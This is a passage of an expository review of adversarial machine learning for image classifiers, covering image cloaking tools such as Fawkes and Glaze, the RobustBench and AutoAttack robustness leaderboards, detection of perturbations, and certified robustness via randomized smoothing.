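Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues described why an ad network would perturb an existing image, but their attacks on ad blockers were demonstrations. Most ad blockers recognize advertisements by comparing web addresses and page code with lists, so an ad network gains little by fooling a visual detector that few people use. Their work suggests that small perturbations can suit a real attacker's needs, but it does not show that any ad network has used them.

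Image cloaking, which is unrelated to the cloaking of phishing sites, is a better counterexample because large numbers of people have used it. In 2020, Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a program that slightly alters photographs of a person before they are posted online. A face recognition model trained on the altered photographs should learn a misleading version of the face and fail to recognize the person in ordinary pictures. In 2023, the same laboratory released Glaze, which alters artworks so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong style.

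Users of both tools start from a particular image and need the change to be hard to notice, because they want their friends, or the people who buy their art, to see the same picture as before. The tools calculate the change by optimizing it against a neural network, so their users do compute gradients, though many probably don't know it. Instead of an ℓp norm, both tools use measures designed to reflect human vision to limit the perturbation.

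In this case the person who perturbs the image wants protection, and the model's owner wants to defeat that protection. The perturbation also works through the training data, whereas most attacks described so far target a model that has already been trained.

The protection has not held up well. Shan's group reported that Fawkes protected its users at least 95% of the time and worked in every test against the commercial services of the day. In 2021, Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that newer face recognition models could defeat the protection on pictures collected earlier, even if the models' developers had made no special effort to defeat it. By then, people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

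Glaze's creators reported success rates above 92% in normal use and above 85% against people who tried to get round it. Robert Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and similar tools in 2024 and concluded from a study with human judges that all of them were easy to bypass. Glaze's creators have warned that it is not a permanent solution.

The order in which the two sides act explains much of why small perturbations work well for attacking a finished model but poorly for protecting a picture. An attacker can tailor the perturbation to a model that already exists, while a person who posts a protected picture has to commit first and cannot change the copies that others have already saved. The protection has to work against every later model, including models designed to ignore the perturbation.

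### Explanations for the missing attacks

Apart from image cloaking, recorded examples of people using small perturbations outside research are hard to find. Apruzzese and colleagues were more cautious than their paper's title suggests, writing on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". People who still consider the threat serious can explain the lack of recorded attacks in at least three ways.

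One explanation is that few classifiers protect anything worth stealing. This may be true of the image classifiers in most research, and of visual ad blockers. It doesn't explain the phishing results, since Yuan and colleagues cite FBI figures that rank phishing as the most common form of cybercrime. Phishers have strong financial motives and face detectors that use deep learning, yet the tactics researchers have identified are simple.

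Another possible explanation is that victims don't notice the attacks. The AI Incident Database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, so attacks that people can't see are unlikely to appear in it. The explanation is plausible for a content filter that makes millions of decisions a day with nobody to complain when one is wrong. It is less convincing for phishing emails, because users report many of those that get past the filter, and specialists then examine them.

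The best-supported explanation is that attackers have easier methods. Phishers can blur a logo or hide the page from the scanner, and the Microsoft team found simpler ways into the systems it tested. But this depends on current defenses, and attackers may turn to small perturbations if companies block the easier methods. Spammers moved their text into images only after filters had become good at reading text, and phishers may have blurred their logos because detectors had learned to match exact copies.

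Companies and researchers can reasonably draw different conclusions from this. A company with a limited budget should deal with blurred logos first. Apruzzese and colleagues saw value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are the common ones. Carlini and colleagues had earlier asked that defenses withstand attackers who know everything about them. Researchers have more reason to prepare for attacks that nobody has used yet, but they still need to say who might use them and when.

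In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini distinguished between three aims: general robustness, robustness to the worst case and robustness to practical attacks. He compared the field unfavourably with cryptography, which had produced a "basically perfect" cipher in six years. Researchers on adversarial examples, he said, were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. He asked "Who even is the adversary here?" and called for more attacks and defenses on practical systems, where he thought the field still had a chance.

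Carlini's example was a 2019 defense that responds to an attack with "You are being evil" instead of labels. It appears to detect suspicious series of queries, much like the lockout that Evtimov and colleagues recommended. He added that he did not believe the defense worked, but he liked the problem it addressed, in which an attacker has to interact with a service that can watch and respond.

### Incident data that would settle the matter

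Apruzzese and colleagues called for forensic research on adversarial examples, meaning methods for working out how someone made an input after it was used in an attack. Researchers first need a random sample of malicious inputs that reached their targets, including those the model confidently accepted. User reports, like the emails Boulila and colleagues collected, are a start, but they leave out attacks that no user noticed.

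The sample also has to be large. If investigators examine n randomly chosen attacks and find no small perturbations, they can be 95% confident that the true share p is below the value at which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad p=\frac{3}{n}$$

With 100 attacks, the share could still be almost 3%, or about 265 of the 9,000 pages that Apruzzese's company dealt with in a month. Investigators would need about 3,000 attacks to rule out a share above one in a thousand. Both figures assume that they recognize every perturbation they see.

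For that, companies would need to keep the exact files, the version of the model that classified them and its scores. When attackers start from a known image, such as a bank's logo, investigators can subtract the original to recover the change. They can then add random noise of the same size to copies of the original and run the same model on them. If the model recognizes the noisy copies but misses the attacker's version, the particular pattern of the change caused the error, and blur or poor image quality is a less likely explanation.

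Query logs could help show how the attacker found the pattern. A long series of nearly identical submissions before the attack would suggest trial and error. If the logs contain no such series and the pattern also fools a publicly available model, the attacker may have computed gradients on that model and relied on transfer.

Knowing how attackers respond when a defense improves would also help. A company could train its detector to cope with blurred, stretched and missing logos, then compare successful attacks from the months before and after. If phishers switched to faint perturbations, robust accuracy would then measure a threat the company actually faces. If they relied more on hiding their pages from the scanner, a more robust image classifier would add little protection.

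## What robustness leaderboards made count as progress

In 2017, Mądry's group released adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits) and challenged other researchers to break them. A public table for each network ranked the attacks by how much they lowered its accuracy. This is a good way to test a single defense. The group had measured 45.8% accuracy under attack for its CIFAR-10 network, and a much stronger set of attacks later lowered this only to 44.04%, so the original figure was roughly right.

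The challenges were less useful for comparing attacks, and could not be used to compare defenses. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) reported in *RobustBench* that the best attack on the CIFAR-10 network led the second by 0.03 percentage points, and the second led the third by 0.04. On 10,000 test images, those gaps amount to three and four images. They suspected that some attacks had become too specialized to this one heavily tested network.

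Other researchers had tried to rank defenses. Two contests at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, ended on fixed dates, so they showed only which defenses were best at the time. A website called RobustML listed inventors' claims about their defenses and relied on volunteers to test them, but volunteers did so too rarely. In new papers, researchers tested their own defenses with attacks they had chosen and tuned themselves, so scores were hard to compare across papers.

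### Four attacks with nothing to tune

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. A network gets credit for an image only if all four fail.

The first attack is projected gradient descent with a step size that adjusts itself during the search. A researcher who chose the step size by hand could accidentally overestimate a defense, because the attack can fail when its steps overshoot or are too small to make progress.

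The second attack uses the same search with a different loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, gives an attacker almost nothing to follow when a network is extremely confident. Suppose a network's three highest scores are 10 for the correct class, then 6 and 2 for two wrong ones. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the network's answers unchanged, but the cross-entropy falls from about 0.02 to about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. A computer using ordinary precision rounds this to zero, and the gradient vanishes too. Croce and Hein's alternative is

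$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Its value is −0.5 before and after the multiplication, so inflating the scores no longer hides the way to an error.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a particular wrong label, and succeeds if that perturbation is within ε. The last one, Square Attack, searches by trial and error without using gradients, so it can find errors in a network whose gradients are useless.

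A tutorial in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the software's documentation, runs the first two attacks on 50 images, 46 of which the network had classified correctly. The first attack caused errors on 19 of those 46, and the second on one of the remaining 27, which left accuracy at 52%. An ordinary version of projected gradient descent had left it at 58%.

AutoAttack doesn't require users to choose any settings, so two laboratories that test the same network should get nearly the same score. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 models from recent papers and found lower accuracy than published in all but one case, often by more than 10%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

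### Who may enter

A defense can stop a fixed attack without being robust, as Tramèr's group had pointed out. RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce, Hein and others launched in 2020, deals with this partly by excluding defenses whose robustness AutoAttack is likely to measure inaccurately. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimization while classifying. The documentation makes an exception for methods with provable guarantees.

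Entrants must have a public paper and share the trained network with the organizers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The main rankings use an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet. Other rankings cover ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and common corruptions such as fog.

The organizers also invite people to submit adaptive attacks. The leaderboard lists each entry's accuracy under AutoAttack but ranks entries by the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has produced. A warning appears if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since an attack without gradients shouldn't do better than attacks with them. This happened with a network whose inventors had claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.5%, and running Square Attack 30 times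 instead of once reduced it to 7.4%.

The second score has mattered near the top of the table too. RobustBench lists three entries whose inventors added a component to a robust CIFAR-10 network that was already on the leaderboard:

| Added component | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack only | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
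| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Each addition appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but the improvement disappeared under a better attack. For the neural ODE, the better attack used perturbations computed on the original network. For MeanSparse, it replaced the added component with an approximation when computing gradients. MeanSparse's improvement also disappeared on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, where its robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below that of the network it had modified.

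These corrections show that the provision for adaptive attacks works when somebody uses it. But the top score of 73.71% is the same in both columns, so no submitted attack has improved on AutoAttack for that network, and it is hard to tell how many people have tried. Having two columns also makes it easy to quote the wrong record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used only the AutoAttack scores and named MeanSparse the most robust entry, with 75.28%.

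### The record from 2017 to 2026

These are the main records for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, measured with the strongest known attack on each network. Each date is that of the paper or the conference that published it.

| Date | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | What the entry relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Mądry's adversarial training |
| 2019 | 53.08% | 84.92% | A loss that balances clean and robust accuracy |
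| Late 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | A much larger network and extra photographs |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | New ways of altering the training images |
| Mid-2023 | 70.69% | 93.25% | 50 million synthetic images |
| Late 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | A modified network design, with the same number of synthetic images |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network |

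The 2024 record was still first in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first, and the 98 CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel analysed in July date from 2018 to 2024.

Because several teams entered more than one network, the leaderboard allows some fairly clean comparisons of what produced the gains. The October 2020 record came from a large network that reached 65.87% when trained with extra photographs. The same design reached 57.14% without them, almost 9 points less. A smaller network from the same team reached 62.76% with the extra photographs, so the larger size added about 3 points.

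New training ideas also improved results, though only modestly after 2019. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) plotted the best results without additional data. They rose from 44.04% to 53.08% with the balanced loss of 2019, then to 53.42% with early stopping, and eventually to 61.10% with a better network design.

Croce and colleagues mark entries that use extra data because it gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. The mark does not cover synthetic images, presumably because the image generators learned from CIFAR-10's own training set, but a short note mentions them. The 2024 record therefore counts as using no extra data, although its training included 6,000 synthetic images for every real one. Judging whether a new training method is better than an old one requires comparing networks of similar size trained on similar data, and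 the overall ranking does not do this.

### How far more data and larger networks can go

The 2024 record came from a study of how much further this approach could go. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. They also varied the quality of the images. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

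$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become, and both B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90% even with unlimited perfect images.

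Bartoldson's group also matched the previous best method with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use, by choosing a better balance between network size and data. Adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training because it runs ten attack steps on every batch. The record network took more than 10²¹ operations to train, and the group estimates that matching people would take about 10³⁰, around a billion times as many.

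An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong by a lot, and it applies only to this way of training this family of networks. But even a rough estimate is enough to argue against trying to reach human performance by buying more computers.

Bartoldson's group ran a small study with people, using images on which AutoAttack had fooled the record network. One picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse. The network failed on about 26% of test images, and the group estimated that roughly 10% of test images no longer fit their labels. If the network failed on all of that 10%, then nearly four in ten of its recorded failures were on images that people would also get "wrong".

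This result is a problem for the leaderboard because Croce and colleagues took its perturbation limits from earlier papers, assuming that perturbations within those limits leave the true label unchanged. The problem may also grow as networks improve. Bartoldson's group cites experiments by Gaziv and colleagues in which perturbations built to fool robust networks fooled people more often than those built to fool ordinary networks.

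### Carlini's plateau

In his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed a graph of the CIFAR-10 robustness record. When AutoAttack appeared in 2020, he was optimistic because the points lay roughly on a line that would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. But "We plateaued," he said. He added that researchers had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very little progress on a problem that any five-year-old can solve. He thought the problem might have been too hard, since the attacker knows everything about the model and can change every pixel.

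The leaderboard's scores are clearer evidence of a slowdown than of a plateau, at least for the period Carlini was describing. The best score rose from 59.53% when AutoAttack appeared to 73.71% in 2024, a gain of 14 points in four years, compared with 15 points in the three years before. But nearly half of the 14-point gain came in 2020. From October 2020 the record rose by less than 8 points in almost four years, and it has not risen since, so "plateau" is a better description now than when Carlini used it.

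His comparison with a five-year-old also needs adjusting. If Bartoldson's estimate is right, people would score about 90% on these images, which is where Carlini's line was heading. The best network scores about 16 points lower, still a large gap for ten classes of tiny photographs.

A flat record can mean that a problem is hard or that people have stopped working on it. Only 14 of the 98 networks in the April 2026 table are dated 2023 or 2024, and none is dated later. The computing power needed is a plausible reason. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested its networks on only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images because of limited computing power, and got scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. A group with so little computing power will not train a network on 300 million images. The record up to 2024 is therefore better evidence that the problem is hard than the record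 since.

### What the ranking leaves out

The table shows clean accuracy but does not rank by it, and gives readers little idea of how much clean accuracy the robust networks have lost. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 entries, Bunzel found a published clean accuracy for an ordinarily trained network of the same design, and the robust networks were 7.9 points lower on average. The ten most robust entries did better, averaging 93.7%, but the best ordinary classifier of any design reaches 99.5%. On CIFAR-100, the average loss for identical designs was 14 points.

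Even among robust networks, the top-ranked one may not be the best choice. The sixth-place entry, MixedNUTS, combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy is 95.19%, about 1.5 points above the leader's, and its robust accuracy is 69.71%, 4 points below. By Goodfellow's formula, the leader makes fewer errors overall only if attackers supply more than 27% of the inputs.

Efficiency also doesn't improve an entry's rank. Three entries described in their notes as focusing on fast adversarial training rank 78th, 80th and 82nd. The computation that Bartoldson's group saved would not have improved its rank if the group had stopped after matching the old record. A network with a robust accuracy of only 32.64% ranks 92nd, although it comes with a mathematical proof covering 32.24% of the test images. No attack can lower its score by more than 0.4 points, whereas every score above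 it could still fall.

The entry rules exclude most randomized classifiers and those that adapt to each input by running an optimization. Croce and colleagues recognized that this could bias the leaderboard and promised to relax the rules once reliable tests exist. Robust accuracy counts only correct labels, so a classifier that declines to answer, or a detector that raises an alarm, gets no credit for recognizing an attack and no separate penalty for refusing a benign image. This shuts out the kind of system that Brown and colleagues had in mind for their contest to tell birds from bicycles.

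A high rank is also a poor guide to how a network handles other kinds of change. An example in Ecosyste.ms' copy of the documentation shows the weakness in fog that Ford and colleagues had found. In the thickest fog, an ordinary network gets 74.4% of images right, while three ℓ∞-robust networks get between 22.0% and 38.8%.

Robustness leaderboards deliberately do not model real attackers. In the white-box setting, every defense faces an attacker who has full knowledge of the model and never has to avoid detection, pay for queries or print anything on paper. Croce and colleagues stated plainly that a good result on their leaderboard does not guarantee safety in a real deployment. They cannot be blamed for not measuring this, but a research group that wants to show progress has an obvious incentive to work on what the leaderboard does measure.

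### Are the perturbations too easy to detect?

In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) questioned whether anyone could use AutoAttack's perturbations in practice. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. The perturbations look random to the eye but change the strength of these patterns in a consistent way. They trained a simple classifier on clean and attacked images to recognize this change.

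For an ordinary ImageNet network, they measured how often AutoAttack caused an error and how often it did so without setting off the detector:

| ℓ∞ limit | Attack causes an error | Attack causes an error and goes undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 8.7% |
| 2/255 | 100% | 28.0% |
| 1/255 | 99.9% | 43.6% |

A detector caught every AutoAttack example on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) used this result to criticize the leaderboard in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* On CIFAR-10, two older attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier got past a similar detector 43% and 53% of the time. The researchers concluded that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, and that using it as the benchmark might hold back defenses that would be useful in practice.

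They also argued that results on tiny images do not generalize. When they enlarged ImageNet images from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels, the share of AutoAttack's perturbations that went undetected fell from 11.0% to 4.3%, while the share for the two older attacks changed much less.

A basic limitation of the experiments is that the networks had no defense. AutoAttack can use perturbations of any size up to ε because the benchmark only checks whether one of them causes an error. The table above shows that against these undefended networks, an attacker who wanted to stay hidden could keep perturbations within an eighth of ε and still succeed almost every time. The results might be more relevant to robust networks, which are harder to fool with small changes, but Lorenz and colleagues left combining detection with adversarial training for later work.

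Nobody in these experiments tried to fool the detector, either. Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2017 that attacks designed to evade detectors can succeed, and a detector trained to recognize the patterns of one attack looks easy to fool.

False alarms are another reason for doubt. The papers report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms into one number. If the tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the ImageNet detector's F1 score of 87.1 at 8/255 implies that it rejected about 29% of clean images. A second version, which also examined the network's internal values, rejected about 5%. The CIFAR-10 detector rejected about 4%, which is less than adversarial training usually reduces accuracy. That would be a good trade-off if the detector withstood an adaptive attack.

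The effect of resolution is partly arithmetic. If the limit on each pixel stays the same, doubling an image's width and height doubles the largest possible ℓ2 size of the perturbation. This gives the detector more evidence, and the attacker needs less of the allowed change per pixel. Croce and colleagues use a smaller limit for ImageNet, 4/255, at which 8.7% of attacks got past the first detector. The general warning about CIFAR-10 is still sensible, because the best methods for 32-by-32-pixel images are probably not always the best for larger ones.

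How damaging the critique is depends on what the leaderboard is for. Lorenz and colleagues doubted that it could serve as a key indicator of robustness in practical applications. Its creators wanted to identify the training methods that really make networks more robust within a stated limit, and the critique doesn't undermine that aim, because whether a perturbation looks suspicious is irrelevant to it. Still, RobustBench's home page announced that it would track "the *real* progress in adversarial robustness", which a reader could reasonably take to include robustness to attackers who need to avoid detection.

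### What 264 more images are worth

The 2024 record raised the best score from 71.07% to 73.71%, which means AutoAttack failed on 264 more of the 10,000 test images than it had against the previous best network.

By the standard Gilmer and colleagues recommended, which starts from real attackers, this gain is almost no progress, since it does not correspond to any attacker that anyone has described. An attacker who submits ordinary photographs until one is misclassified would need about 16 tries on average instead of 15, because clean accuracy rose slightly. The gain would matter to an ad blocker that faced exactly this threat model, but its developers would first have to check that the improvement carried over from photographs of frogs and trucks to advertisements.

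The record counts for more by the standards of Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide. The claim is precise, the organizers tested it themselves, and anyone with a better attack can lower the score. If AutoAttack has come close to the worst case, the record is a real improvement in a worst-case measurement, but a small one, since the attacker still succeeds on more than a quarter of the images.

Ilyas and colleagues would be most interested in why so much data was necessary. The scaling study fits their expectation that robust networks need more examples, but the score doesn't show which patterns the new network stopped using. Bartoldson's horse image that no longer looks like a horse may be more informative than the 264 images, because it suggests that fooling this network sometimes requires changing what people see.

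Gilmer and Ford would want the network's results on other kinds of unfamiliar data before calling it an improvement. There is some reason to expect good results, because when Croce and colleagues compared the networks they had collected, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on photographs from other sources. But that comparison predates the 2024 network, and averages like these can hide very low accuracy on one kind of corruption, such as fog.

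## What a proof of robustness does and does not secure

A certified defense, unlike most entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the model's answer on a given image. As long as attackers stay within that limit, no later attack can succeed on that image, which ends the cycle of defenses being proposed and then broken. Certified defenses should therefore show what, if anything, security requires beyond robustness to perturbations of limited size.

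Most early proofs traced how a perturbation could spread through a network, and none of these methods worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) instead proved a guarantee about the majority vote among any classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had introduced the method earlier with a weaker guarantee.

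### A vote among noisy copies

To certify one image, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and classify the copies. The most common label becomes the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy receives the label. The chance that the true probability is below p is at most 0.1%.
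4. If p is above one half, certify the label for every image within an ℓ2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "panda". Then p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, and the certified radius is 1.16. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A perturbation of size 1.16, spread evenly over all of them, changes each by about 0.003, or three quarters of one of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker can also concentrate the change in fewer pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 25 steps in each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps in each of 1,000.

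The radius has the same formula as the distance that Ford and colleagues estimated from errors in noise. They had to assume a flat decision boundary, but the guarantee for the vote needs no such assumption, because a flat boundary is the worst case. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, all its noisy copies shift by δ too. Among all classifiers that give the label to a share p of the original copies, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even that classifier still gives the label to a share

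$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the shifted copies. In the panda example, a shift of 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the votes and a shift of 1.0 leaves at least 63%. The majority is safe until the shift reaches 1.16. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the underlying network may be as fragile as before.

Large radii require a lot of noise, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, p is only 0.99993 and the radius is only about 3.8σ. But more noise makes the copies harder to classify.

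Certification is also slow. It took 110 seconds per ImageNet image in 2019, and according to *RRISE* (2026), certifying the 50,000 images usually used for testing takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. A service that only needs an answer can use 100 copies and respond in 0.15 seconds, but with that setting the classifier in Cohen and colleagues' test abstained on 12% of ordinary images. They also pointed out that an attacker who stays within the certified radius can push the vote close to a tie and force the service to abstain. Frequent abstentions could be a serious failure for a spam filter or a border gate.

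### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The largest single improvement came from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, and gave the cleaned copy to an ordinary classifier. For the ImageNet results, they downloaded both models and used them without further training.

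| Method | Test images | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best of 11 earlier methods in the 2022 comparison | varies | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Off-the-shelf diffusion model, 2022 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Diffusion model and a classifier trained on difficult noise, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

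The 2022 method was clearly ahead at small radii but behind at radius 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suggested that the diffusion model adds details from another class to very noisy images. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the classifier further on cleaned images, leaving out those that no longer show the original object. This raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 29.5% to 39.4%. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cleans each noisy copy several times with different random choices and takes a vote. It reported an average improvement of 7% over existing methods.

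The 2025 figures are from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They searched for noise that the diffusion model would remove badly and trained the classifier on the results. With only 100 test images, the margin of error at radius 0.5 is about 9 points either way, so 74% is not clearly better than 71.1%. The lead at radius 1.5 is too large to be due to chance, but much of it may come from ordinary fine-tuning. A classifier they fine-tuned on randomly chosen noise, as Carlini's group had done on CIFAR-10, scored 49% at that radius.

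Each row of the table also combines several classifiers, because researchers choose the best noise level for each radius, whereas a company has to choose a single classifier. The 2022 classifier that reaches 71.1% at radius 0.5 certifies nothing at 1.0, while the one that certifies 13.1% of images at 3.0 certifies only 50.0% at 0.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second model to choose the noise level for each image, and proves that the certificate holds as long as this choice stays the same throughout the certified region. This system certified 60.6% of images at 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. In the paper's own tests, however, the 2022 method with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at every radius up to 1.5, though it certified nothing at 2.0.

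The 2022 result supports the view that adversarial examples are ordinary test errors. Carlini's group gained 14 points at radius 0.5 using image generation and recognition models that others had built, and they say they needed no new technical ideas. Making fewer mistakes on noisy images was enough, as Ford and colleagues would have predicted.

### The argument that certificates may harm security

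*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, by Andrew Cullen and three colleagues, argues that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security." The first reason is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is correct. A classifier that labels every image a panda would receive a certificate for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive one. Researchers who calculate certified accuracy know the true labels and count only correct answers, but a deployed system does not have those labels.

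A certificate for a received image can still be informative. Suppose the image has a certified radius of 1.16 and the sender altered it by less than that. The original then lies inside the certified region, so the model gives it the same label and the alteration cannot have changed the answer. To get a certificate for a wrong answer, an attacker must have moved the image at least that far or started from one that the model already got wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known limit, but they doubt that deployers know the limit. Gilmer and colleagues had the same objection to most research on small perturbations.

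Cullen and colleagues' second reason is that certificates can help attackers. Anyone who learns that an image has a certified radius of 1.16 can skip all smaller perturbations. The researchers conclude that a certified model may be less secure than an uncertified one, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. This is sensible for a service that attackers can only query, but attackers who have the model can calculate the certificates themselves. And a certificate only speeds up the search for errors that already exist. Showing harm would require comparing the work needed to fool the original classifier with the work needed to fool the smoothed one when its certificates are public.

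Certificates may also lead people to drop other precautions, since a manager who hears that a model has "guaranteed" robustness might see no need for them. *Position* supports this with an analogy to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about what published statistics reveal about individuals. Critics say companies can use that guarantee mainly for appearances. *Position* does not describe a company harmed by relying on a robustness certificate, so this harm is plausible but undocumented.

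The best-supported objection concerns what the certificates cover. They say nothing useful about rotating an image or shifting it sideways, and an attacker can also switch to a different norm. For an image with d values, an ℓ2 radius r guarantees safety against ℓ∞ perturbations only up to

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt d}$$

For ImageNet, √d is 388, so covering the leaderboard's ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table above.

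The same mismatch appears in a security application. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares ℓ2 certificates with ℓ∞ attacks of the same numerical size. Accuracy under attack was always higher than certified accuracy, by up to 30 points. The paper correctly calls this a consistency check, since the certificates do not cover all the ℓ∞ attacks. A detector that measured 25 features, for example, would need a certified ℓ2 radius five times the ℓ∞ limit to cover them all.

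### Proposals for making certificates useful

Cullen and colleagues want researchers to study how a company would use a certificate alongside its other checks, for instance by passing the radius on to a human reviewer. They also want fair comparisons of how much computation and memory each method needs. Randomized smoothing needs many passes through a model, but these can run in parallel and need little extra memory. Methods that trace perturbations through the network may need only one pass, but they use far more memory and work with fewer network designs. The VNN-COMP competition compares methods of the second kind on shared code and hardware, and a similar competition could compare both kinds.

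They also propose certificates for several norms at once, for changes that ℓp norms can't measure, such as edits to text, and for systems other than classifiers. They want tests on more varied data than MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a way to explain what a radius means for a particular dataset. Within a radius of 2 around an input, there might be many other genuine examples in one dataset and none in another.

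They also recommend shared, carefully checked code, like that of the OpenDP project for differential privacy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) supports this recommendation with an audit of AuditVotes, a method that discards some of the noisy copies before the vote. In the version of the AuditVotes paper it examined, the theorem calculates the radius from the label's share of the remaining copies, but the proof uses the label's share of all copies.

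The difference can be large. Suppose the filter keeps 60% of the copies and 99% of those receive the label "panda". With σ at 0.5, the theorem gives a radius of 1.16. The proof uses shares of all copies, which are 59.4% for "panda" and at most 0.6% for any other label. Cohen and colleagues' more general formula, which also accounts for the second most common label, gives a radius of only 0.69 for those shares.

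### A floor under worst-case accuracy

*Position* answers two objections to its argument: that some protection is better than none, and that researchers are writing for technical readers who understand the limits. It replies to both that careless presentation may mislead people outside the field. That is a good argument for describing certificates more carefully, but it does not reduce their mathematical value.

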